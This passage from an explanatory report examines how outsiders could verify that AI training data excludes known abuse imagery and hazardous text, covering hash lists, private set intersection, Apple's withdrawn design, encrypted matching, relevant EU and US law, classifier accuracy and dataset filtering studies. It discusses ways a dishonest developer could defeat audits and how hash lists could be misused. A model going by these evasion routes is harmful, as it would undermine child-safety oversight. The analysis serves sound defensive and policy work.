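Victims would face a further risk. Someone who had an abuse image could confirm that it was on the list, and rough reconstructions could circulate as new images of the abuse. The evidence that images can be reconstructed from their hashes is strongest for PhotoDNA, which is widely used for these lists. According to Ofcom, organisations that keep CSAM hash databases share them only under contract. Apple's plan would have put the list on people's phones, but only in encrypted form.

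Nobody can take back a list once it is public, so its keepers also have to consider methods that don't exist yet. Anyone who had kept a copy of a 2009 PhotoDNA list could now use the methods published in 2026 on it.

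## How could outsiders run the check without seeing the data?

Developers and the keepers of hash lists both have reasons to keep their hashes private, so an outside check has to compare two sets that their owners don't want to reveal.

The developer can scan its own data and report the result, give its hashes to the verifier, or let an auditor scan the data on the developer's premises. The developer and verifier can also use private matching.

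### Four arrangements

| Arrangement | What each side learns | Who must trust whom | What a dishonest party could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer scans and reports | The verifier learns only what the developer reports. The developer needs the hash list or a service that checks against it. | The verifier trusts the developer for everything. | The developer can skip data, set a strict threshold or understate the matches. |
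| Developer hands over hashes | The verifier gets a hash of every submitted item. The developer learns only what the verifier tells it. | The developer trusts the verifier with the hashes. The verifier trusts that they come from the real data. | The developer can submit false or incomplete hashes. The verifier can search for unrelated pictures. |
| Auditor scans on the premises | The auditor can see the data. The developer learns little about the list if the auditor keeps control of it. | Both sides trust the auditor, who trusts the developer to show all the data. | The developer can hide a dataset. The auditor can leak one. |
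| Private matching | The verifier learns the matches, or only whether there are any. The developer may learn the length of the list. | Both sides trust the cryptography or the hardware. The verifier also trusts the developer's inputs. | The developer can submit false or incomplete hashes. The verifier can add unrelated entries to the list. |

Amazon's scan of web data is an example of self-reporting. This arrangement takes the fewest resources, and the developer can delete any matches before training starts. But outsiders can't check the report, and a careful developer may look worse than a careless one because it reports matches that the careless one never looked for.

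When the developer hands over its hashes, the verifier chooses the threshold and can repeat the comparison whenever the list grows. But the developer loses control of the hashes, and the verifier could use them to test for any picture or, if they are PhotoDNA hashes, to reconstruct rough images.

An auditor on the premises can compute the hashes with its own software, so the developer can't supply false hashes for the files it shows. In *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models*, Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur (2024) propose requiring developers and data vendors above a certain threshold to disclose their training datasets to a third-party evaluator. They also explain that this would be hard to enforce because, while computing power requires large data centres, a dataset fits on hard drives and can move through hidden channels. An auditor may therefore not know about datasets the developer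 hasn't shown.

Private matching avoids giving anyone a full view of the data. Reuel and colleagues list private third-party access to datasets as an open problem, but the cryptography for exact matches is well understood.

### Private set intersection, step by step

Private set intersection (PSI) lets two parties find the items that their sets have in common without revealing the rest. In one common version, each side scrambles its perceptual hashes with a secret number. A public cryptographic hash function wouldn't be enough, because either side could apply it to the perceptual hash of any picture it had and look for the result in the other's list.

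For example, suppose a public rule has turned the developer's hashes into the numbers 2, 3 and 9, and the verifier's into 3 and 6. The developer's secret number is 3 and the verifier's is 5. All the arithmetic is modulo 23, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 23.

1. The developer raises its numbers to the power 3, which gives 8, 4 and 16, and sends them to the verifier.
2. The verifier raises these to the power 5 and gets 16, 12 and 6.
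3. The verifier raises its own list to the power 5, which gives 13 and 2, and sends these to the developer.
4. The developer raises them to the power 3 and returns 12 and 8, in the same order.
5. The verifier finds 12 in both sets. It is in first place among the returned numbers, so the first entry on the list, 3, is also in the developer's data.

This works because the order of the two scramblings makes no difference:

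(x³)⁵ = (x⁵)³ = x¹⁵.

The verifier never sees 2 or 9, and the developer never sees 6. With numbers this small, anyone could find the secrets by trial and error, but real systems use numbers so large that nobody knows a practical way to find them. Each side still learns how many items the other submitted.

### Apple's 2021 design

Apple's withdrawn plan for iCloud used a more elaborate form of PSI. *The Private Set Intersection (PSI) Protocol of the Apple CSAM Detection System* (Decentralized Thoughts, 2021) explains it in detail. The phone held the photos and Apple held the hash list. In an audit of training data, the developer would hold the data and the verifier would hold the hash list.

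1. **Blinded hash list.** Apple would scramble the listed hashes with a secret number and put the resulting table in every phone's operating system. The entries would look random to the phone, so its owner could neither read the list nor tell whether a photo had matched.
2. **Encrypted vouchers.** For each photo bound for iCloud, the phone would compute a NeuralHash and look in the places where the table would hold that hash if it were listed. It would make an encryption key from what it found there and use the key to lock part of a "safety voucher", which it uploaded with the photo. Apple could rebuild the key only if the photo's hash was on the list.
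3. **A minimum number of matches.** Each voucher would also contain a low-resolution copy of the photo, locked with a second key that was the same for all of a user's photos. An unlocked voucher would give Apple only one share of the second key. The shares work like points on a curve. Two points determine a straight line but one does not, and a more complex curve takes more points. Below the threshold of 30 matches, Apple could read none of the copies.
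4. **Fake matches.** The phone would sometimes send a synthetic voucher that looked like a match but held a useless share. Apple might be able to unlock 95 vouchers from one user, of which 25 were real matches and 70 were synthetic, and it would have no way to tell how many were real.

Above the threshold, Apple could open low-resolution copies of only the matching photos. Educated Guesswork quotes Apple as saying that a second, independent perceptual hash would then filter out pictures altered to cause a false match. Human reviewers would look at the rest.

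The design also protected users against a corrupted list. Apple would include only hashes that at least two child-safety organisations under different governments had supplied independently. It would publish a root hash, a single value computed from the entire encrypted list, so that users could check that they all had the same list. An auditor visiting Apple could confirm that nobody had added or removed entries, without seeing the raw hashes. A developer under audit would want similar protection, since a verifier could otherwise add entries to find out whether the developer had used a competitor's pictures.

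### What would have to change for training data

The 30-match rule does not suit an exclusion claim, because a single listed picture in the training data makes the claim false. It also would not protect an honest developer, since at the rate Apple measured, a billion harmless photographs would produce about 30 false matches, enough to reach the threshold.

Apple's table would also have left out some of the listed hashes, according to Decentralized Thoughts, because each hash had only two possible places in it and listed hashes sometimes needed the same ones. These omissions hardly matter when looking for someone with hundreds of listed pictures, but an audit would not check for the pictures whose hashes were left out. The post describes a different table layout that would hold the whole list.

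Apple's design also depended on exact matches. Private matching is simpler if altered copies have identical hashes (Caudill, 2021), but NeuralHash often gives them different ones, so an audit that copied Apple's approach would miss many altered pictures.

Finally, Apple wrote the software on the phones, and security researchers could inspect it, whereas a developer under audit runs its own servers and can change what they send.

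Apple paused its plan to scan users' photos for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in 2021 and dropped it in December 2022 (TidBITS, *Apple Explains Pullback from CSAM Photo-Scanning*, 2023). Erik Neuenschwander, its director of user privacy and child safety, later said that scanning could give data thieves new openings and lead to bulk surveillance (IAPP, *Apple details CSAM scanning halt*, 2023). Gardner (2023), a child-safety campaigner, wrote to Apple that the plan had shown privacy and child safety could coexist. Neuenschwander's objections are weaker for training data, because the developer has already copied the pictures to its own servers and a scan doesn't search anyone's phone.

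### Why matching within a distance costs more

Ordinary PSI finds only identical hashes, because the scrambling hides how close two hashes are.

One way around this is to add every nearby hash to the list. For a 96-bit hash and a threshold of 8 bits, the number of entries needed for each listed picture is

C(96, 0) + C(96, 1) + … + C(96, 8) ≈ 146 billion,

where C(96, k) is the number of ways to choose which k bits differ. For PDQ, with 256 bits and a threshold of 30, it is about 10³⁹. Neither is feasible for a list of a million pictures.

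The other way is to compute the distance between every pair of hashes while they stay encrypted. Checking a billion pictures for exact matches against a list of a million means scrambling and looking up roughly a billion hashes. Comparing every pair takes 10¹⁵ distance calculations, and encryption makes each one much slower.

### Matching encrypted hashes

*Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* (Singhi, Yadav and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind built for a different purpose. Companies that generate images would store encrypted hashes of them, so that people could check whether a picture they found was AI-generated. The system combines DinoHash, a 96-bit neural-network hash, with multi-party homomorphic encryption. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. In the multi-party version, several parties each hold part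 of the key and must cooperate to decrypt a result.

The software encrypts each bit of a hash separately. To compare two hashes, the computer produces an encrypted 1 wherever their bits differ, adds these up and checks the total against an encrypted threshold, such as 8. It then combines the results for all the stored hashes into one encrypted bit. The key holders decrypt only that bit, which is 1 if any stored hash is close enough and 0 if none is.

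This protects both the stored hashes and the query, even from the computer that does the computation, unless too many key holders collude. In an audit, it might reveal too little, because a verifier that queried one listed hash at a time would learn that something in the training data was close to it, but not which picture to examine for a false match.

Singhi and colleagues also overstate the protection. They say it makes forced collisions impossible because an attacker never sees the stored hashes, but an attacker who has a listed picture can force a collision without seeing them.

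#### Accuracy

An encrypted comparison should give the same answers as an ordinary one, so the accuracy depends on DinoHash. Singhi and colleagues tested it on a million AI-generated images. They cropped 20% from each side, compressed the images heavily and made other edits such as blurring. On average, DinoHash kept 12% more bits correct than earlier hashing and watermarking methods.

They calculated the false-match rate instead of measuring it, on the assumption that the bits behave like independent fair coin tosses. For a threshold of 8 bits, that assumption gives

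1.46 × 10¹¹ ÷ 2⁹⁶ ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁸

per pair. NeuralHash fell far short of this ideal on faces. DinoHash may well do better, but only a measurement on realistic pictures could show by how much.

#### Running cost

Comparing two encrypted hashes took 137 milliseconds on a server with 56 virtual processors and 1.3 seconds on a laptop using four cores. A query against only 1,000 stored hashes therefore took more than 100 seconds. At the server's speed, checking a billion pictures against a million listed ones would take

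10¹⁵ × 0.137 s ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁴ s,

or about 4.3 million years. The work can be divided among computers that nobody has to trust, since none of them can decrypt anything, but a million such servers would still need more than four years. This was an early version without graphics processors, and better software would help, though it would need to be many thousands of times faster to make such a scan affordable.

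Singhi and colleagues acknowledge that their system may not be practical at scale. They suggest adapting a system that Worldcoin uses to compare iris scans, which splits each code among several servers. It is faster, but the servers must not pool their parts. Another option, Apple's Wally search system, saves time by searching only some clusters of the database, so an audit would miss any copy in a skipped cluster.

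### Trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor designed to stop all other software on the machine from reading or changing what runs inside it. It can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of which program it ran. In an audit, both sides could inspect the matching program beforehand, send their encrypted hashes to the TEE and receive only the agreed result.

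Running the check inside a TEE takes much less computation because the program works with decrypted hashes. If a single processor core can compare a billion pairs a second, it would finish the 10¹⁵ comparisons in about 12 days. The program can also use any threshold and return the details of each match, so the verifier knows what to examine.

But both sides have to trust the chip's manufacturer, which designed the protection and controls the keys behind the attestations. They also have to trust that the program has no flaws and that nobody with physical access to the chip can extract its secrets. That last assumption is riskier for the verifier if the machine is in the developer's building.

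Singhi and colleagues sketch a less resource-intensive version of their system in which a TEE hashes each generated image and splits the hash among several databases, without storing the image. The databases could also publish a proof that each answer was correct. Proving that a match exists is fairly easy, but proving that there is no match anywhere in the database takes a lot of computation. Singhi and colleagues argue that the proof of a match is usually the important one, but an exclusion claim depends on proving that there is no match.

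### Private matching doesn't verify the inputs

None of these methods shows that the developer submitted its real training data, or all of it. In the small PSI example, the developer could leave out the 3 and submit only 2 and 9, and the verifier would find no match even though every step worked as intended. Decentralized Thoughts describes the same weakness in Apple's protocol, where a phone that doesn't follow the protocol could replace its values with random ones. Homomorphic encryption computes correctly on whatever hashes it receives, and a TEE's attestation identifies the program but not the source of its input.

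Privacy can even make cheating easier, because a verifier who sees only scrambled values can't spot problems that an auditor might notice by opening the files, such as a supposed crawl of the whole web that contains only landscapes.

Cryptography can solve part of the problem. In the sketch by Singhi and colleagues, the person asking about a picture proves that the submitted hash was computed from it, without revealing the picture. A similar proof would stop a developer from inventing hashes, but the developer could still submit genuine hashes of only a harmless part of its data. A commitment, a published value that fixes a dataset in advance, would stop the developer from swapping the data later but wouldn't show that the dataset was complete.

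### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU to publish a summary of their training content. The official form, in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), covers every stage of training, including fine-tuning. In one section, companies give a general description of their measures to avoid or remove illegal content, with blacklists, keywords and classifiers listed as examples. They could describe a hash scan there, but the form doesn't require them to mention one or to report how many matches it found.

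The AI Office, which enforces these rules for the European Commission, can check whether a developer has filled in the form correctly, but the notice rules out checking "whether specific content has been used or not for the training". Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, though according to the Commission's *General FAQ*, developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to publish a summary.

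The summary might still help a verifier indirectly. The developer must name the large public datasets it used, and outsiders could scan those themselves, as Thiel did with LAION-5B. But the developer reports the number of images only as one of three broad ranges, the highest being "more than 1 billion". A developer with three billion images could therefore submit hashes of 1.1 billion without contradicting its summary.

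The AI Office also has broader powers to demand documents, evaluate models and restrict access to them, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act a más de 30* (2026) reports that they went to more than thirty companies, and that one strand focused on those that hadn't published a summary or joined voluntary talks. The AI Office might obtain details of a developer's filtering through such a request, but it would be investigating a particular company, not routinely auditing training data.

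A separate EU ban on AI systems that generate CSAM took effect on 2 December 2026, as 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. The ban concerns what a system produces, so it doesn't establish a check on a model's training data.

California's disclosure law requires developers of generative AI to post documentation about their training data. The text in AGORA's *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)* lists twelve items, including the sources of the datasets and whether they contain copyrighted or personal information. The item closest to filtering is whether the developer cleaned or modified the data, and why. The text doesn't mention hash matching or an audit, and developers may give the amount of data in general ranges. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025), notes that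 the law has no compliance mechanism.

US federal law requires online services to report suspected CSAM they find, but a recent ruling suggests they don't have to look for it. In July 2026, a federal judge dismissed a lawsuit over abuse images on iCloud and said it was up to lawmakers to solve the problem, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Judge dismisses lawsuit against Apple over alleged child sexual abuse material* (2026). The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reports in *躲过328亿美元天价赔偿* (2026) that she wrote that federal law didn't require Apple to use existing technology or develop new tools to find such material in its cloud. The case concerned users' files, not training data, and the plaintiffs were considering an appeal.

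### Who may hold the lists and the images

A verifier also needs lawful access to the hash list, and someone needs lawful access to the pictures that match. Organisations share CSAM hash lists only under contract, so an independent auditor can't simply download one. A blinded list like Apple's could make sharing easier. Sending links to Microsoft's PhotoDNA service, as Thiel's team did, works only for pictures that are still online.

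The restrictions on the images are stricter. Apple stated in 2021 that NCMEC was the only non-governmental organisation in the United States that could legally possess CSAM, and that Apple therefore couldn't create or inspect the hashes itself. Companies such as Amazon do look at some suspected images to report them, but an outside auditor can't assume it may do the same. Without clear legal permission, the auditor would have to send each match to an organisation such as NCMEC or the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, and rely on that organisation to determine whether the match was real.

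## What about hazardous material that is new, or is not an image?

Even if the developer is honest and the matching is private, a hash list covers only material that somebody has already found, judged and fingerprinted, so it doesn't include newly made pictures. PhotoDNA and PDQ also don't work on text, because they measure edges and patches of brightness in an image. Developers look for new images with machine-learning classifiers, and for copies of text by comparing sequences of words.

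### Images on no list

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) found more AI-generated child sexual abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Some of these images reach hash lists. According to OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, a guide for software developers, NCMEC offers one list of AI-generated CSAM and another of other known material. But a web crawler may find an image before anyone has added it to a list.

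A classifier is a model that estimates how likely a picture is to belong to a category, so it can flag a picture nobody has seen before. Companies often use classifiers and hash lists together. Runway's *Our Approach to Child Safety* describes using both to check everything its users provide.

Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* describes two ways to build a CSAM classifier. Some developers train it on real abuse images, which few organisations may lawfully hold. Others avoid those images by combining a nudity detector with software that estimates age. A classifier trained on real images can recognise abuse in which the child's face is hidden or the nudity isn't explicit, but the combined approach tends to miss these. Two classifiers can therefore give different results for the same picture even when both work as designed.

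### OpenAI's image classifier

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI released a classifier that flags possible CSAM and separately signals whether the image may be AI-generated. Vetted organisations can use it for free. OpenAI (2026) also published a model card, a document that describes how a model was built, what it is for and how well it performs. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, welcome the model card as a first in a field where outsiders have had almost no information about how well classifiers work.

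OpenAI trained and tested the classifier on access-controlled data from past cases, in partnership with NCMEC. The card also covers deduplication, the removal of repeated pictures. Without it, copies of one picture could be in both the training and test data, which would make the classifier seem better at recognising new material than it is.

Two measures describe a classifier's accuracy. Precision is the share of flagged images that really are abuse images, and recall is the share of abuse images that the classifier flags. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) gives OpenAI's estimate for images that its users had uploaded. The new classifier would flag 48% fewer of them than OpenAI's existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones. Precision would therefore rise by a factor of

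1 ÷ 0.52 ≈ 1.9,

which agrees with OpenAI's statement that flagged images were about twice as likely to contain abuse. The estimate doesn't show how high precision is. If one flag in 100 was right before, about one in 52 would be right now.

Three companies that tested the classifier early reported further figures, each measuring something different. Reviewers at fal confirmed 72% of its high-confidence flags as new CSAM, a measure of precision. SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children, a measure of recall for one kind of image. At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. None of these figures applies directly to training data. Precision falls as the material gets rarer, and Amazon's scan found that known CSAM is rare in web data.

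The card's most troubling figures are its detection rates by race. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, the main detection signal caught about 61.3% of abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other groups reported. They credit OpenAI for publishing the gap and think other classifiers probably have similar ones, but nobody can check because their makers don't publish such cards.

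The gap also affects how much a scan with no flags proves. Suppose a dataset contains three unlisted abuse images, and the classifier's chance of missing one doesn't depend on whether it missed the others. If all three are tagged as Black, it misses them all with probability

0.387 × 0.387 × 0.387 ≈ 0.058,

or about one time in 17. For the other groups the figure is between one in 270 and one in 1,100. A clean result is therefore much weaker evidence that the data contains no abuse images of Black children.

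According to Rodriguez and colleagues, the limitations listed in the card include the lack of common standards in the field and the difficulty of working with such sensitive data. They add that the US racial categories in the test don't measure how people look, so the gap may not have a simple cause such as skin tone.

### Why outsiders can't easily repeat a classifier's verdict

Anyone with the picture, the hash function, the listed hash and the threshold can recompute a hash match and should get the same answer. If the two sides still disagree, someone with lawful access can compare the picture with the listed original.

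A classifier gives a picture a score, and there is no original to compare the picture with. A reviewer who wants to confirm the score has to judge whether the person shown is a child and whether the picture meets the legal definition. The Canadian reviewers who checked Thiel's matches in LAION-5B set some pictures aside because they couldn't determine the person's age.

Repeating the score is also difficult, because the verifier needs the same version of the classifier and the same cut-off. OpenAI provides its classifier through an online interface. Users send pictures to OpenAI and receive scores, so they have no copy of the model to keep for a later check. To get access, an organisation must be able to review flagged content and report it to NCMEC, according to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026). An independent researcher may not qualify.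 A rival AI company would have to send its training pictures to OpenAI. If OpenAI scanned its own data this way, outsiders would have to trust the company under audit to run the classifier as well.

A verifier could avoid some of these problems by keeping a fixed copy of a classifier and running it on the developer's premises. The result would still be narrower than the exclusion claim, because it would show only that one version of one classifier, at one cut-off, flagged nothing that reviewers confirmed as hazardous.

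### Does removing the pictures remove the ability?

People often want hazardous material kept out of training data because they don't want the model to be able to produce it. *Datensatzfilterung taugt nicht gegen CSAM*, a German news report published by pressetext in July 2026, says researchers at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security found that dataset filtering is no use against CSAM. This matches the finding of *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025), whose lead author works at CISPA.

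The study tested a much stricter filter than a hash list. Child-safety organisations recommend removing all pictures of children from datasets that include adult sexual content, to stop models from combining separate concepts in the way NIST warned about. OpenAI, Meta and Google are among the companies that have pledged to follow these organisations' recommendations.

Creţu and colleagues first asked whether software can find all the pictures of children. They compared more than 20 methods that used the image, its caption or both. The best caught 93.9% of the children in a test set, and it wrongly flagged 35% of the pictures without one. Suppose 7% of a two-billion-picture dataset shows children. The same method would leave

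2,000,000,000 × 0.07 × 0.061 ≈ 8.5 million

pictures of children in the data.

They then trained image generators from scratch on two datasets, once with all the pictures and once after filtering. Because experiments with real CSAM would be illegal and unethical, they used a child wearing glasses as a harmless substitute, with the glasses representing sexual content. People rated whether each generated picture showed a child wearing glasses.

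If each attempt succeeds with probability r, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ.

The researchers measured a model's resistance by the smallest n for which this chance reaches 95%.

| | CC3M | LAION-Face |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures before filtering | 2.3 million | 34.3 million |
| Share removed by the filter | 27.2% | 26.7% |
| Estimated pictures of children left | 9,800 | 519,000 |
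| Attempts needed with hand-built prompts | 12 | 9 |
| Attempts needed with automated prompting | 9 | 7 |

Twelve attempts correspond to a success rate of about 22% per picture, so the filter was a minor obstacle. It did make raters less confident that the pictures showed a child with glasses, and the children looked older, about 15 on average instead of 7 or 8. But after brief further training on pictures of children, the filtered models needed at most one more attempt than the unfiltered ones. Anyone who can download a model's weights can train it further, so Creţu and colleagues conclude that such filtering gives limited protection to closed models and none to open ones.

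Filtering also changed how the models drew harmless subjects. When asked for a mother, the filtered models drew older women, and one model had more trouble drawing playgrounds, presumably because the filter had removed most pictures of playgrounds.

The main weakness of this evidence is that glasses stood in for CSAM, and real CSAM might be harder or easier for a filtered model to produce. The models were also small by commercial standards. Creţu and colleagues expect larger datasets to make misuse easier because the same filter would miss more images, and the results from their two datasets fit that pattern.

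### Where filtering worked better

Filtering can block simple requests if it removes a concept completely. Creţu and colleagues describe an earlier model whose developers removed every picture of a person from the training data and then couldn't get it to draw people. They also tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 on Sprigatito, a Pokémon character that first appeared after the model's training, and no prompt they tried produced it. After further training on 200 pictures of the character, 87 of 100 generated images showed Sprigatito wearing glasses, so even a perfect filter would not have prevented someone from teaching the model the missing concept.

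In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) reported a much better result for text about biological threats. They filtered such text out of the training data, then trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The models showed little of the hazardous knowledge they were tested for and did no worse on unrelated tasks. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of text about biological threats, far more than models protected by other methods could. But the models could still use hazardous information if someone supplied it, for example through a search tool.

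The difference probably has to do with what each model has to learn. An image generator can learn the general idea of a child from a small set of pictures and combine it with everything else it can draw. Specialised biology consists of many separate facts that a model can't easily work out from harmless text.

Neither result supports relying on a list of known items. The biology filter removed text on a whole subject. Deleting only listed documents would leave others that contain the same facts, so confirming that the listed documents are absent from the training data is weak evidence that a model lacks the knowledge in them.

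### Matching text by its wording

The usual way to find near copies of text is to compare short runs of consecutive words, called shingles or n-grams.

- Leave the dough to rest overnight in a cool dry place.
- Leave the dough to rest overnight in a warm dry place.

Each has 11 words and therefore nine three-word shingles, starting with "leave the dough" and "the dough to". The changed word appears in three of them, so the sentences share the other six. Jaccard similarity is the number of shingles that two texts share, divided by the number of different shingles in the two together:

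6 ÷ (9 + 9 − 6) = 0.5.

Identical sets of shingles score 1, and texts with no shingle in common score 0.

Comparing full sets of shingles for billions of documents would take too long, so developers use MinHash, which estimates the similarity from a short sketch of each text. A hash function gives every shingle a number that looks random, and the sketch records only the smallest number in each text. The two sentences have 12 different shingles between them, and each is equally likely to have the smallest number. The two recorded numbers match only if one of the six shared shingles has the smallest, so the chance of a match is 6 in 12, which equals the Jaccard similarity. Developers repeat this with many hash functions and use the fraction of matches to estimate the similarity.

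MinHash is the closest thing text has to a perceptual hash, because similar wording produces similar sketches. Developers already use it to remove near-duplicate documents from training data. In principle, a verifier could use it to compare a developer's documents with a list of hazardous ones.

But MinHash measures wording, not meaning. A third instruction might read, "Let your bread mixture stand until morning somewhere chilly and free of damp." It gives nearly the same advice as the first sentence but shares no three-word shingle with it, so their similarity is 0. The version with "warm" scores 0.5 even though it gives the opposite advice about temperature. A French translation of the first sentence would also score 0. Shorter shingles don't solve this, because a good paraphrase replaces most of the individual words and a translation replaces nearly all of them.

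Paraphrased text is a bigger gap than redrawn images. Redrawing a picture to escape a match takes some work and may lose detail, whereas a language model can paraphrase a text in seconds and keep every fact. Textbooks, lecture notes and encyclopaedias also explain the same facts in different words, even when no one is trying to evade a check.

### Fingerprinting a whole dataset

*Datasig*, a tool from the security company Trail of Bits, applies MinHash to entire datasets. The company designed it to help organisations establish which data a model was trained on without storing the data. Datasig hashes each item, such as an image or a text sample, then applies MinHash to the set of hashes instead of a set of shingles. The fingerprint of the whole dataset consists of 400 values.

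Trail of Bits gives an error margin of about 5% for a fingerprint of this length. This fits the mathematics of MinHash. With 400 values and a true similarity of 50%, the standard deviation of the estimate is

√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 400) = 0.025,

so most estimates fall within five percentage points. The company tested the tool on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training pictures and 10,000 test pictures.

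| Datasets compared | True similarity | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Full training set with itself | 100% | 100% |
| Full training set and half of it | 50% | 52.5% |
| Training set and test set | 0% | 0% |
| Both sets combined, and the test set | 14.28% | 13% |

The last row shows a problem for exclusion claims. The combined set contains every test picture, but the similarity is only about 14% because the combined set is seven times as large. By the same arithmetic, a billion-item dataset that contained all 1,000 items on a forbidden list would have a similarity of one in a million to that list, and the two fingerprints would almost certainly have no values in common.

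Datasig can still help show whether two datasets are largely the same, but a dishonest developer could make small changes unnoticed. Suppose it replaced 100,000 items in a dataset of a billion. The similarity between the old version and the new one would be about 0.9998, and all 400 values would stay the same with probability

0.9998⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 0.92.

Datasig also recognises only identical items. It first computes an exact hash of each one, so if a developer recompressed every picture, the fingerprint would make the collection look entirely new.

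### Models that complete text removed from their training data

Even if wording could be matched perfectly, we would still need to define what it means for a model to have been "trained on" a text. A common definition counts a text as part of a dataset if the two share at least one run of n tokens. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this definition works.

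1. They trained language models from scratch on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web text.
2. They gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and checked whether it continued with exactly the next 25. The model with 1.6 billion parameters did so for 151,598 passages.
3. They removed those passages from the training data.
4. They trained new models from scratch on the remaining text and repeated the test on the removed passages.

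When the filter removed only exact copies of the 50-token passages, the new models still completed about 40% of them word for word. For the 1.6-billion-parameter model, that is about 60,000 passages. When the strictest filter removed any stretch of text that shared five or more consecutive tokens with a passage, the models still completed about 1% of the passages.

Most of the surviving passages can be explained in one of two ways. Either the training data still contained near copies or shorter fragments of the passage, or the passage was so predictable, such as a counting sequence, that a model could continue it without having seen it. An exact text filter therefore fails much as a cryptographic hash of a picture does, because a small change is enough to break the match.

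The results make it hard to choose n. If n is 50, a developer can truthfully say that a passage is not in the data even though the model reproduces it. If n is 5, two unrelated documents would count as overlapping because both contain a common phrase such as "at the end of the". Developers have used different rules to check whether test questions had leaked into their training data. According to Liu and colleagues, OpenAI looked for overlaps of 50 characters for GPT-4, while Meta used runs of eight tokens for Llama 3. An exclusion claim about text therefore means little unless the developer states the rule.

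Liu and colleagues also showed that someone can deliberately satisfy the definition and still teach a model the target text. For six texts, they built training examples that shared no run of the chosen length with the target, and models trained further on these examples could still complete it. They argue that a better similarity measure would not fix this, because the definition ignores what the person preparing the data already knew. This is a serious objection when the developer may be dishonest. For ordinary web data, the drop from 40% to 1% suggests that a strict filter removes most of what a model would otherwise reproduce.

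The findings also imply that a model's ability to recite a passage doesn't by itself prove that the passage was in its training data, at least under a definition based on exact copies. This matters for tests that look for training data by questioning the finished model.

### Publishing sensitive answers as hashes

A public list of hazardous text, like one of images, could help the people it is meant to hinder. *Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) addresses a similar problem in tests of what AI models know. An ordinary bioterrorism exam published with its answers would serve as a handbook, so the paper proposes hashmarks, which are tests whose questions are public but whose answers are published only as cryptographic hashes.

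Several experts write questions and hash their own answers. An auditor then sends each expert the other experts' questions, and they hash their answers to those too. The auditor sees only the hashes of the answers, and keeps a question only if enough experts answered it and their hashes agree. Anyone can then hash a model's answer and check whether it matches.

Since a cryptographic hash matches only an exact copy, each answer needs a single standard form, such as the standard name of a chemical. The answer also has to be hard to guess. For a yes-or-no question, an attacker can hash "yes" and "no" and see which one matches. Bricman therefore recommends questions whose answers are obscure but unambiguous.

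Bricman also recommends a deliberately slow hash function, set to take about a minute per guess on one processor core. Hashing each answer together with its question prevents anyone from preparing one table of hashes for all the questions. At a minute per guess, trying 10,000 candidate answers to one question would take about a week. But an attacker could ask a language model to rank the candidates first, and if the right answer were among the top 100, finding it would take under two hours. Bricman acknowledges this weakness and aims only to make guessing require too much computation to be attractive. Language models have improved since 2023, so the protection is probably weaker now.

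A hash list of hazardous text would have the same problems, along with some that hashmarks avoid. Long passages are hard to guess, but changing one word stops a cryptographic hash from matching. Short items such as names or formulas have a standard form, but they are easier to guess. MinHash would tolerate small edits, but it hashes short phrases separately, so an attacker could guess them one at a time.

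Slow hashing would also slow the check. Scoring a model on a hashmark means hashing one answer per question, but a scan has to hash every passage in the training data. At a minute per hash, a billion passages would take about 1,900 years on one core. If each listed item had its own added text, as in a hashmark, the scan would take that long for each item.

Hiding which entries matched would not fully solve the problem either. Bricman points out that if a system reveals only how many answers are correct, an attacker could change one answer and see whether the total falls. A developer that learned only its number of matches could likewise remove one document and rerun the comparison to see whether the number falls. Private matching would have to limit repeated queries to prevent this.

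Like private matching, hashmarks have no way to ensure honesty, since a model that knows an answer can give a wrong one.

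## How can a checked dataset be tied to the model trained on it?

Even a perfect scan of a dataset doesn't show that the developer trained the model on that dataset and nothing else. To establish this, the verifier needs evidence about the training run or the finished model.

### Commitments and Merkle trees

A developer can commit to a dataset by publishing a value computed from it. The simplest commitment is a single cryptographic hash of the whole collection. If the developer later replaces even one file, the hash no longer matches. But a verifier who wants to check one file has to hash the entire collection again.

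A Merkle tree avoids this. The developer hashes each file, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until only one value, the root, is left. For four photos, with H as the cryptographic hash function, the tree looks like this:

```
              root = H(h12, h34)
              /                \
     h12 = H(h1, h2)      h34 = H(h3, h4)
       /       \            /       \
      h1       h2          h3       h4
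   photo 1   photo 2    photo 3   photo 4
```

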